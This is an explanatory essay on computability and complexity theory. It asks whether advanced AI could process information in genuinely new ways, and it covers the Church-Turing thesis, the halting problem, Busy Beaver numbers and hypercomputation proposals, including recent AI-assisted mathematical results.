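# Could advanced AI process information in ways unknown to humans, and what does the theory of computation rule out?

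## What a computation is, and what would make one new

The theory of computation is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, and how efficiently. Its two main parts are computability theory, which separates the problems that some program can solve from those that no program can, and complexity theory, which classifies the solvable problems by how much time and memory they require. It began in the 1930s, before general-purpose electronic computers existed, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and a few other logicians tried to define precisely what it means to calculate something.

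For an advanced AI, a "new way of processing information" might mean getting answers that no present computer can get. It might also mean getting familiar answers faster, by an unfamiliar method, or on an unfamiliar kind of machine. Theorems rule out some of these possibilities and leave others open.

### Functions, algorithms and hardware

A function, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that pairs each input with one output. Multiplication, for example, pairs 12 and 34 with 408. A function specifies the output but not how to find it. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions for finding the output that a person or machine can follow without ingenuity. Hardware is whatever carries out the instructions, whether a clerk with a pencil or a silicon chip.

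The function, the method and the physical system that carries it out can each change while the other two stay the same. A laptop can switch to a different method of multiplying and still get the same products on the same chip. A clerk and a chip can both multiply by the method children learn at school. And one chip can multiply numbers and then sort names using much the same kind of procedure, a sweep through a list.

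Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, use John Conway's Game of Life to show that different algorithms can compute the same function. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and every cell updates at the same instant according to the state of its neighbours. A machine that changes one cell at a time cannot carry out that procedure directly, but it can work through the cells one after another and finish with the same grid, so it computes the same function by a different algorithm. The example also shows that algorithms are not fully independent of hardware, because the hardware determines what counts as a single step. Copeland and Shagrir point out that, for a slime mould, extending a pseudopod is a basic operation.

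Computer scientists have not agreed on exactly what an algorithm is. Some define it through an abstract machine, others as a class of equivalent programs. They have no settled test for when two programs are the same algorithm, so it is sometimes unclear whether an algorithm is new, although plenty of cases are clear enough.

### Turing machines

The standard definition of what a program can do comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", was to find a procedure that would decide whether any given logical statement is provable. Turing began with a person calculating on paper and kept only what the calculation needs. A Turing machine has only a finite number of internal states, a tape of unlimited length divided into squares, and a finite table of rules. It reads one square at a time. For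 each combination of state and symbol, the rules fix what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

Two rules are enough for a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. This one follows an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*:

| State | Symbol read | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 0 | right | B |
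| B | blank | 1 | right | A |

The same entry describes a machine that adds, with four working states and a halting state. It represents a number n as a row of n + 1 ones. To add 3 and 4, it starts with a row of four ones and a row of five, separated by a single 0. It erases the leftmost 1, moves right and replaces the 0 with a 1, then goes back and erases one more 1 from the left end. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7. The machine's table refers to marks and not to numbers, which are the reader's interpretation of the tape.

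A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right answer on every input. The definition deliberately sets no limit on time or tape, so no function counts as uncomputable merely because a particular computer is too slow or too small. This makes negative results strong, because if no Turing machine can compute a function, no ordinary computer of any size can either.

In the same paper, Turing also invented a single machine that can do the work of all the others. He began by writing each machine's rule table as text. Each state becomes the letter D followed by a number of A's, each symbol becomes D followed by a number of C's, and a few more letters stand for the moves. Replacing each letter with a digit then turns the text into a single whole number. Turing did this for his version of the alternating printer and got a 47-digit number.

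The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. To the right of the description, it keeps a running record of what the described machine's tape contents, position and state would be. In each cycle, the universal machine reads the current state and symbol from the latest entry in the record and searches the description, rule by rule, for the rule that matches. It marks the instructions in that rule, copies the latest entry with the prescribed change, and starts again. These steps need only finding, comparing, copying and erasing, which small rule tables can do.

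The program is therefore data on the tape, and it can be changed without changing the machine. Every programmable computer works this way, although its memory is finite. Turing's universal machine could run any new program written for such a computer, however surprising, given enough tape and time.

### Growth rates

Complexity theory studies how long computations take. Running time in seconds depends on the chip as well as the algorithm, so theorists count basic steps and ask how the count grows with the length of the input, usually written n. They mostly look at the worst case, and they ignore constant factors, so algorithms that take 5n² and 100n² steps are both "order n²", written O(n²). The table gives the values of four growth rates, where log n is the base-2 logarithm, roughly the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1.

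| n | n log n | n^1.585 | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 38 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 664 | 1,479 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | about 56,900 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Unlike the others, the last column grows exponentially. At a billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could only increase n by about ten in the same time.

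### Two ways to multiply

The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two-digit numbers need four single-digit products, and three-digit numbers need nine. Addition takes only about n steps, because it needs just one pass through the digits.

In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than order n² steps. According to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he reasoned that people had been multiplying for some 4,000 years and would have found a faster method if one existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old in the audience, set out to prove the conjecture and refuted it in less than a week.

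His method saves one product in four. To multiply 12 by 34, split the numbers into their digits: a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, d = 4. The answer is

100 × ac + 10 × (ad + bc) + bd.

The school method computes ac, ad, bc and bd separately. But the middle term needs only the sum ad + bc, and

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

So three products are enough: ac = 3, bd = 8 and (1 + 2)(3 + 4) = 21. The middle term is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, and the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. This method needs a few extra additions and subtractions, which take little computation.

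For longer numbers, the letters stand for blocks of digits. With 1,234 × 5,678, the blocks are 12, 34, 56 and 78, and the three products are 12 × 56 = 672, 34 × 78 = 2,652 and 46 × 134 = 6,164. The middle term is 2,840 and the total is 7,006,652. Each of the three products can be computed the same way, as can the smaller products that result. Doubling the number of digits therefore triples the work, whereas it quadruples the work in the school method. This is why the work grows as n^1.585 (2 to the power 1.585 is about 3). Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* reports that for thousand-digit numbers, the school method needs a million single-digit products and this method needs fewer than 57,000.

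On short numbers, the extra additions in Karatsuba's method take more time than the method saves, so Python uses the school method up to about 630 digits and Karatsuba's beyond that. The running time of later methods grows even more slowly with the number of digits, n. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, describes an algorithm of order n log n, but it is "galactic", meaning faster only on numbers too long ever to occur. In October 2026, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm whose running time grows very slightly more slowly than n log n, which many theorists had thought was the limit. All these methods compute the same function, multiplication, which people have computed since Sumerian times.

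### P and NP

Complexity theorists group problems, usually yes-or-no questions, into classes by growth rate. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. "Is the third of these numbers the product of the first two?" is in P because the multiplication method taught in school answers it in polynomial time.

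The class NP contains the problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) gives the standard example, the travelling salesman problem: given a list of cities and the distances between them, is there a round trip through all of them no longer than x? Adding up the distances on a proposed route is quick. Finding a short enough route by trying them all is slow, because even twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips. There are cleverer methods, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time.

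Every problem in P is also in NP, because one way to check an answer is to solve the problem from scratch. Most theorists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version of this conjecture. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the algebraic version had long been regarded as a "warmup" for the original.

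### Five things "new" could mean

The claim that an AI system has invented a new kind of computation could mean five different things, and a different kind of limit applies to each.

| What is new | What the system would do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Solve a problem that no Turing machine solves | The Church-Turing thesis and its physical version |
| Efficiency class | Solve in polynomial time a problem thought to need far longer | Lower bounds, hardness hypotheses, the extended Church-Turing thesis |
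| Algorithm | Compute a familiar function by unfamiliar steps | Lower bounds for that function |
| Hardware | Run on a new kind of physical device | The laws of physics |
| Internal representation | Encode information in a form that people do not use | No limit of its own |

Some of the limits in the right-hand column are much better supported than others. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a definite procedure. Copeland and Shagrir consider the arguments for it more than sufficient, though short of a mathematical proof. The physical Church-Turing thesis extends the claim to every physical device, and they consider it unknown whether that is true. The extended Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine with random bits can simulate any physical computer with at most a polynomial slowdown, but quantum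 computers put this in doubt.

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain number of steps. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least order n steps, because any method must read the digits. Where proofs are missing, theorists rely on hardness hypotheses, which are unproved assumptions that a problem has no algorithm faster than a stated rate. These can be false, as Kolmogorov's was. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted a much more important one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this result does not make P equal to NP.

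Fast multiplication methods show what an internal representation is, which is easy to confuse with the algorithm. They treat the digits of a number as the coefficients of a polynomial, so that 325 becomes 3x² + 2x + 5 and 273 becomes 2x² + 7x + 3. Multiplying the polynomials coefficient by coefficient takes as much work as the school method. But you can also describe a polynomial by its values at enough different points, and then you only have to multiply the two values at each point. At x = 1 the polynomials have the values 10 and 12, so their product has the value 120. The work is now in converting digits to values and back, which a procedure called the fast Fourier transform does. The values hold the same information as the digits, in a form that makes multiplication easy.

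OpenAI's multiplication algorithm keeps this representation, which mathematicians have used for decades. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) explains that the algorithm follows the classic scheme of converting, multiplying point by point and converting back, and is faster because it does the conversions in a new way. It is a new algorithm for computing an old function on ordinary hardware.

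### Three things "unknown" could mean

Karatsuba's multiplication method was unknown in 1959 simply because nobody had found it. Once he had, other mathematicians could follow it in minutes. Long failure to find something is weak evidence that it does not exist. People had used the school method for 4,000 years, and Karatsuba found a faster one in a week of working directly on the problem.

People can also have a result without understanding it. OpenAI's October release included 372 results, such as the multiplication algorithm and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solution. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, had certified that proof. But Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the release's proofs. He quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist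 who had worked on the conjecture for years, calling one construction in its proof "alien craziness". This lack of understanding can be temporary. Moshkovitz was already getting usable explanations of parts of the paper by questioning an AI model.

Other answers are beyond any computer, human or artificial. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Only a new function could be unknown because no computer can compute it. An algorithm that no human has found or can follow is still a list of instructions, so a Turing machine can compute the same function.

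## The Church-Turing thesis and the problems no program can solve

In 1936 the word "computer" usually meant a person, such as a clerk who did arithmetic by following written rules. The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything such a person could compute by following rules, without any insight, given unlimited time and paper. Later writers have applied the name to claims about all computers, or about everything in the physical universe. Copeland and Shagrir warn that these are different claims and that the evidence for the original thesis does not automatically support them.

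### Evidence for the original thesis

The logician Stephen Kleene, who coined the term "Church-Turing thesis", collected four arguments for it. One is that nobody has found a counterexample, although several logicians have tried. Another is that very different definitions of computability pick out the same functions, including four that appeared in 1936: Turing's machines, Church's lambda calculus (a notation for defining and applying functions), Kleene's recursive functions, and a system by Emil Post in which a worker marks boxes and erases the marks.

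These two arguments are inductive, so they leave open the possibility that everyone has missed the same thing. Turing's own argument starts from what a clerk can do. It makes five assumptions:

- What the clerk does next depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind.
- The clerk can see only a limited number of squares at once.
- The clerk's gaze can move only a limited distance in one step.
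- The clerk changes at most one symbol at a time.
- The clerk has a finite number of possible states of mind.

Turing showed that a Turing machine can reproduce each step of any clerk who fits this description, sometimes using several steps of its own. The assumptions limit the clerk, but the limits can be any finite size. A clerk with a trillion states of mind would need an enormous but finite rule table. A reasoner with far more memory and a far wider view than any human could therefore work faster than a clerk without computing any new function.

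Kleene's last argument is based on logic. In Saul Kripke's reconstruction, every computation is a kind of deduction, and logicians can write every deduction in a standard formal language. A Turing machine can find any proof in that language by searching through all of them. The doubtful step is the claim that this language can express every deduction. Turing thought that any argument for the thesis must rest partly on intuition, because the thesis equates an informal idea with a formal one. Some logicians now think the thesis can be proved.

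### From clerks to physical machines

A machine need not work like a clerk who changes one symbol at a time. In the Game of Life, for example, many cells can change at once. Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, analysed such machines in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980). He considered devices that work in separate steps, with each state determining the next. He also assumed that their parts have a minimum size and that influences have a maximum speed, so each part can respond only to its neighbourhood in any one step. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything such a device can, even if all the device's parts work in parallel.

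Gandy's theorem covers digital chips, but not machines that use continuously varying quantities or hypothetical machines whose signals travel infinitely fast. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch made a broader claim, that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine cannot do this perfectly if nature is continuous, because a continuous quantity can have a value whose digits no program can produce, so Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer instead. A Turing machine can still calculate what a quantum computer will do, to any desired accuracy, so quantum computers can solve some problems faster but cannot compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

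Copeland and Shagrir sort the physical versions of the thesis by strength.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour to any chosen accuracy |

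The modest version could be true even if the bold one is false. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a solution to the ordinary wave equation that starts from computable conditions but becomes uncomputable. Nobody knows whether such starting conditions can exist in nature. If they can, the bold version is false, but the modest version would not be refuted, because a spreading wave is not obviously computing anything.

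The super-bold version can fail even where a simulation works perfectly. A material has a spectral gap if a definite step separates its lowest energy level from the next. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and two colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine whether there is a gap for every possible description of how a material's particles interact. A program might simulate any such material for any length of time without settling the question, just as someone can watch a Turing machine run without knowing whether it will ever stop. The researchers acknowledged that the materials in their proof are highly artificial.

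### Why AI cannot compute new functions

The case against an AI system computing a new function has three premises:

1. The system runs on digital hardware.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate anything the system designs for digital hardware.
3. Any other hardware the system might build computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute.

If all three are true, neither the system nor anything it builds can compute a function that Turing machines cannot.

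The first premise is true of present AI. A computer stores a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as fixed-length strings of bits, and the chip's circuits change them by fixed rules.

The second premise is a theorem, which Turing proved by describing the universal machine. It covers neural networks of unfamiliar design and programs that rewrite themselves. Random numbers do not expand what programs can compute. Suppose a program uses coin flips and gives the right answer more than half the time on every input. An ordinary program can work through longer and longer sequences of flips until more than half of all possible sequences lead to the same answer, and that answer must be right. The ordinary program may be far slower, but it computes the same function.

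Only the third premise, the modest physical thesis applied to whatever devices an AI might invent, is an empirical conjecture, and a discovery in physics could refute it. Copeland and Shagrir write that there is "not a shred of evidence" against even the super-bold version in the actual universe, but they think it premature to call that version true. They regard the modest version as unsettled too. Theorists have described imaginary hypercomputers that would compute functions Turing machines cannot, but nobody has shown that one is physically realistic. The first two premises are enough to establish the conclusion for a system confined to ordinary chips, and no discovery in physics would change that.

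### The halting problem

A program that solved the halting problem would take the text of any program and any input, and always correctly report whether that program eventually stops when run on that input. This is easy for many programs, but the difficulty is finding one method that works for all of them. For example, a program that prints "hello" and ends will stop, and one that counts upward forever will not.

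The proof that no such method exists takes a few lines. Suppose somebody has written the program, and call it H.

1. Write a new program, D, whose input is the text of a program P. D begins by using H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, then D loops for ever. If H's answer is that D runs for ever, then D stops.

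H is wrong either way, so it does not solve the halting problem. Mathematicians call this method diagonalization. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in the same order, where each entry records whether that row's program stops on that column's text. The diagonal entries record what each program does on its own text, and D does the opposite of each one. D therefore differs from every row. Since every program has a row, D cannot be a program, and neither can H.

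The proof applies to any H, no matter who or what wrote it or how sophisticated it is. If an AI system produced a billion-line halting checker, anyone could turn it into a D by adding a few lines, and the checker would fail on that D.

Turing's 1936 proof concerned a closely related question, whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever. He used the result to settle the Entscheidungsproblem, the question of whether a general procedure can decide if a logical statement is provable. He showed how to write, for any machine, a statement that is provable exactly if the machine ever prints a 0. A general procedure for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

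The halting problem is solvable for a computer with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input. Such a computer has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually either stop or repeat one, and if it repeats one it will loop forever. But just 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ configurations, so waiting for a repeat is impractical.

### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is one of many problems that no program can solve. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that if a yes-or-no question concerns only the function a program computes, and the answer isn't the same for every program, then no program can answer it correctly in every case. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, we could write a program Q that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then squares Q's own input.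 Q squares its input exactly when P stops on x, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same trick works for "Does this program ever output a password?" and "Do these two programs always give the same answers?" It does not work for questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, or about what the program does in a fixed number of steps, because a checker can read the text or run the steps.

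### What undecidability allows

These theorems rule out a method that works on every program, but not one that works on a particular program or on almost all the programs people care about. Programmers already use tools that prove certain programs will stop, and they can write a program together with a proof that it does what it should.

A halting checker can avoid errors if it is allowed to leave some cases unanswered. If H is such a checker, we can build D as before, but make it also run for ever when H gives no answer. H cannot correctly say whether D halts on its own text, because D would make either answer false. So H gives no answer, and D runs for ever. Anyone who knows that H never makes a mistake can work this out and add the correct answer to H. The improved checker will have a new case it cannot answer, which someone can add in the same way. An AI system could therefore keep getting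 better at the halting problem, and stay far ahead of people, without ever completely solving it.

For any single program and input, some checker correctly reports whether the program stops. If one checker always prints "stops" and another always prints "runs for ever", one of them must be right, though it may be hard to know which. Undecidability is a property of infinite collections of questions, and it does not make any one question unanswerable.

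### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver function, introduced by the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962, shows how quickly the halting problem gets hard. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n working states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. Machines that run forever are not counted.

| n | BB(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
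| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

If you knew BB(n), you could solve the halting problem for every n-state machine on a blank tape. You would run the machine for BB(n) steps, and if it had not stopped by then, it never would. Any larger number would also work. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) uses this to explain why no program can compute even an upper bound on BB(n) for every n. BB(n) therefore eventually outgrows every computable function.

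The fifth value was in doubt for decades. The record machine, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, had been known since 1989, but nobody could show that the other five-state machines still running would never stop. Allen Brady, who had settled BB(4), wrote in 1988 that some of them probably had patterns "beyond our powers of recognition", as Aaronson recalls in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*. Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth ‘Busiest Beaver’* reports that many experts had thought the number might be unattainable.

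In 2024 an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved them wrong. Five-state machines have nearly 17 trillion possible rule tables, but many are equivalent, and the proof needed to list only about 180 million. The group wrote programs to recognise kinds of endless behaviour, such as a machine repeating the same pattern further along the tape. A few machines needed individual proofs. Together these results settled every five-state case of a problem that no program can solve in general. According to the group's paper, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, a contributor called mxdys wrote the whole argument in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and an ordinary laptop can check it in about ten hours.

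The sixth value may be much harder. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The number of steps therefore exceeds a tower of tens whose height is the value of a second tower of tens, and the height of the second tower is the value of a third tower, which has eight tens.

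Size is one obstacle, but even a machine that does simple arithmetic can be hard to settle. A six-state machine called Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half the number to itself, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. It stops only if at some point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and if they do, the machine will almost certainly never stop, but a proof would have to rule out stopping at every later step. Before the fifth value was known, a commenter on Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* joked that superintelligent AIs might manage the six-state machines and then "struggle forever with the 7-state machines". On 30 October 2026, after AI systems had helped to settle many six-state machines, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed 608, up to equivalence, as undecided.

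By ten states the numbers exceed Graham's number, which Martin Gardner described in 1977 as the largest ever used in a serious proof. Mathematicians write it by extending the arrow notation, so that three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation, and so on. The first stage in the definition is 3↑↑↑↑3, which is far too large to write out. The second stage puts that many arrows between two 3s, and Graham's number is the sixty-fourth stage. Aaronson (2026) reported in October that Jeffrey Ketchersid had used Claude agents to show that ten states are enough to exceed it. Before that, the fewest states known to be enough was 13, down from 64 in 2010.

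### Where the usual axioms give out

The usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove the values of some Busy Beaver numbers. These axioms, known as ZFC (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), are enough for nearly all the theorems that mathematicians prove. A Turing machine can list every proof from ZFC, one after another, and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. This machine runs forever exactly if ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZFC cannot prove this.

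Suppose the machine has 230 states and ZFC could prove that BB(230) equals a particular number b. Then ZFC could also prove, by a finite calculation, that the machine is still running after b steps, and therefore that it never stops. ZFC cannot prove that the machine never stops, so it cannot prove the value of BB(230) either. Mathematicians say that the value is independent of ZFC.

People have been looking for the smallest such machine since 2016, and AI models greatly sped up the search in October 2026. The table follows BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, with one detail from Aaronson.

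| Date | States | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeffrey Ketchersid, with Claude |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov, with a formal proof written using Claude |

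One way to shrink the machine is to give it a simpler set of axioms to search. A commenter on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), noted that Glazer's machine uses a surprisingly small theory that is consistent if and only if ZFC is. The true threshold is at least 6 states, because the proof for five states needs nothing beyond ZFC, and at most 215. Aaronson wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether it might be as low as 7.

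BB(230) is still a definite whole number. Someone who adds the axiom "ZFC is consistent" can immediately prove that Glazer's machine runs for ever. The new set of axioms will then fail to settle whether some other, probably larger, machine halts. An AI system could keep adopting stronger axioms and prove more with each, as human logicians already do. But it would need some reason to trust each new axiom, since the old ones can't prove it.

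### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Gödel's theorem has also persuaded some people that human minds can do what no program can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made this argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One version uses the halting checker that never makes a mistake:

1. Suppose that a program, H, captures everything a human mathematician can know about which programs stop.
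2. H never makes a mistake, because it captures real knowledge.
3. The mathematician can build D from H and see that D runs for ever on its own text.
4. H cannot give that answer.
5. So the mathematician knows something that H does not capture, and no such program exists.

If this is right, a computer can never fully match a human mathematician. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some uncomputable physical process, which would make the bold physical thesis false.

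Most philosophers and logicians reject the third step. Hilary Putnam had given the standard reply by 1960. The mathematician can see that if H never makes a mistake, then D runs for ever. A program can work that out too, since the reasoning takes only a few lines. To conclude that D does run for ever, the mathematician must also know that H never makes a mistake. A program that captured everything a mathematician knows would be immensely complicated, and nobody could establish that it never makes a mistake by reading it. Careful people also get such judgements wrong. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

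The second step is also doubtful, because human mathematicians make mistakes. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a mathematician's mind works like a program that sometimes errs, or like a reliable program whose reliability nobody can prove. It does show that no human or machine can have a complete and correct method for judging which programs stop and also know that the method is complete and correct.

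### Limits on prediction

Diagonalization also limits how well a program can learn, which matters for AI because language models are trained largely to predict the next piece of text. In the simplest prediction problem, a program receives a sequence of 0s and 1s and must predict the next digit.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that guesses the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of every program that would have produced the sequence so far. Each extra bit in a program's length halves the weight of its prediction. If some program is producing the sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes only a finite number of mistakes, however complicated that program is.

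No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can compute its next guess and output the opposite, so that the predictor is wrong every time. If the predictor always guesses that the last bit will repeat, for example, the program outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Solomonoff's predictor would make only finitely many mistakes on such a sequence, because a program generates it, so it must differ from every predictor that a computer can run. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's predictor by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to determine how close the approximation is.

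Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked whether a simple program could approach the ideal. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives two negative results. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In Legg's definition, a predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

The first result is that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. The program that produces the opposing sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the predictor fails on a sequence barely more complex than itself. Such predictors exist for every n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so a predictor could store a list of those that keep producing bits, follow one until it gets a bit wrong, and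 then move to the next, though the list takes up a lot of space.

The second result is that for any consistent set of axioms, such as ZFC, there is some n beyond which the axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor is this strong. If they could do so for some very large n, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one about such a predictor, and then run that predictor. The short program would then be a predictor of the required strength. But it would only need to encode the axioms, the search and the number n, which takes only about log n bits to write down. For large n, the program would be much shorter than the first result allows.

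Legg's theorems allow for AI systems that predict extremely well. A large neural network can store a great deal of information in its weights, so the required complexity is not in itself an obstacle. The limit on proof applies only to a very strong guarantee, that the system will eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity. Developers can still prove weaker guarantees or test a system on the data they care about.

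## Proposals for machines that compute more than a Turing machine

In 1999 Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot coined the word "hypercomputation" for computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. Turing had already described a machine that could do this in 1939. A working hypercomputer would refute the modest physical thesis, but nobody has built one. The table lists the best-known designs, each meant to solve the halting problem or an equally hard problem.

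| Proposal | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle machine | A program's number | The machine asks a "black box" whether the number is on a list | Yes or no | The black box exists |
| Accelerating machine | A program | The machine runs it, each step taking half as long as the last | A mark on the tape if the program stopped | Steps can be arbitrarily short |
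| Relativistic computer | A program | A computer runs it for ever while an observer ages a finite amount | A signal if the program stopped | The computer survives for ever |
| Network with real-number weights | A program's number | The network reads one digit of a weight | The digit, which is the answer | Exact weights and no noise |
| Kieu's quantum method | An equation | A quantum system settles into its lowest energy | A solution, if there is one | Unlimited energy and enough time |

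### Oracle machines

Turing's 1939 machine is an ordinary Turing machine with an added oracle, which determines whether a number belongs to a fixed set. As Ord describes it in *Hypercomputation* (2002), the machine marks two squares of its tape and enters a special state. The oracle then puts the machine into one of two further states, depending on whether the number of squares between the markers is in the set. If the set consists of the numbers assigned to all the programs that stop, the machine can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs by consulting the oracle once. It cannot solve the halting problem for machines that have the same oracle, because the diagonal proof applies to them too.

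*Hypercomputation*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that Turing gave no indication of how to build an oracle. Logicians use oracles to compare unsolvable problems by asking which would become solvable if another were solvable.

Ord considers whether nature might supply uncomputable information. Radioactive atoms decay at random, and a record of which atoms decay within a fixed time is almost certainly an uncomputable sequence, because programs can produce only a vanishing share of all infinite sequences. But the record is useless, since it doesn't answer any question chosen in advance. Ord thinks a very fast-growing natural quantity would be more promising. Any upper bound on the Busy Beaver numbers is enough to solve the halting problem, so the quantity would only have to outgrow them, but nobody knows of one that does.

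### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

Early in the twentieth century Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl independently imagined a process that takes one second over its first step and half as long over each later step as over the one before. The total time is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

After n steps, 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds have passed: 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on. The total never goes above 2 seconds, so the process completes all its infinitely many steps in that time. To solve the halting problem, a Turing machine working at this pace runs a given program and changes a chosen square from 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the operator looks at the square.

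The diagonal proof does not rule out an accelerating machine that shows an outside observer whether a program halts. Building the proof's contrary program D would require a machine that halts after determining that a program runs forever. An accelerating machine given such a program never halts, and only the outside observer gets the answer.

Accelerating computers also face a different logical difficulty. In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp that somebody switches on and off infinitely many times at the same accelerating pace, and asked whether it is on or off at the end. Paul Benacerraf replied that the description does not determine the answer, since there is no last switching. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (Müller, 2011) argues that accelerating computers have the same problem, because without a last step the machine's rules do not determine what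 its answer square shows at two seconds. We could add a rule that a square keeps its value unless something changes it, but Müller thinks such rules lead to contradictions, such as a machine that reports whether the last whole number is odd or even. Ord's design reduces this problem by letting the answer square change at most once, though he concedes that other squares may end up with no definite value.

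The physical difficulty is more serious, because a machine whose head moves one centimetre at each step must exceed the speed of light by the 36th step. Brian Davies suggested instead that each machine could build a smaller, faster copy of itself. If the first machine were one metre across and each copy were half the size of the last, the machines would be smaller than an atom after about 34 copies. Davies designed the scheme for the physics of 1850 and accepts that quantum mechanics makes it impossible.

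### Computers near black holes

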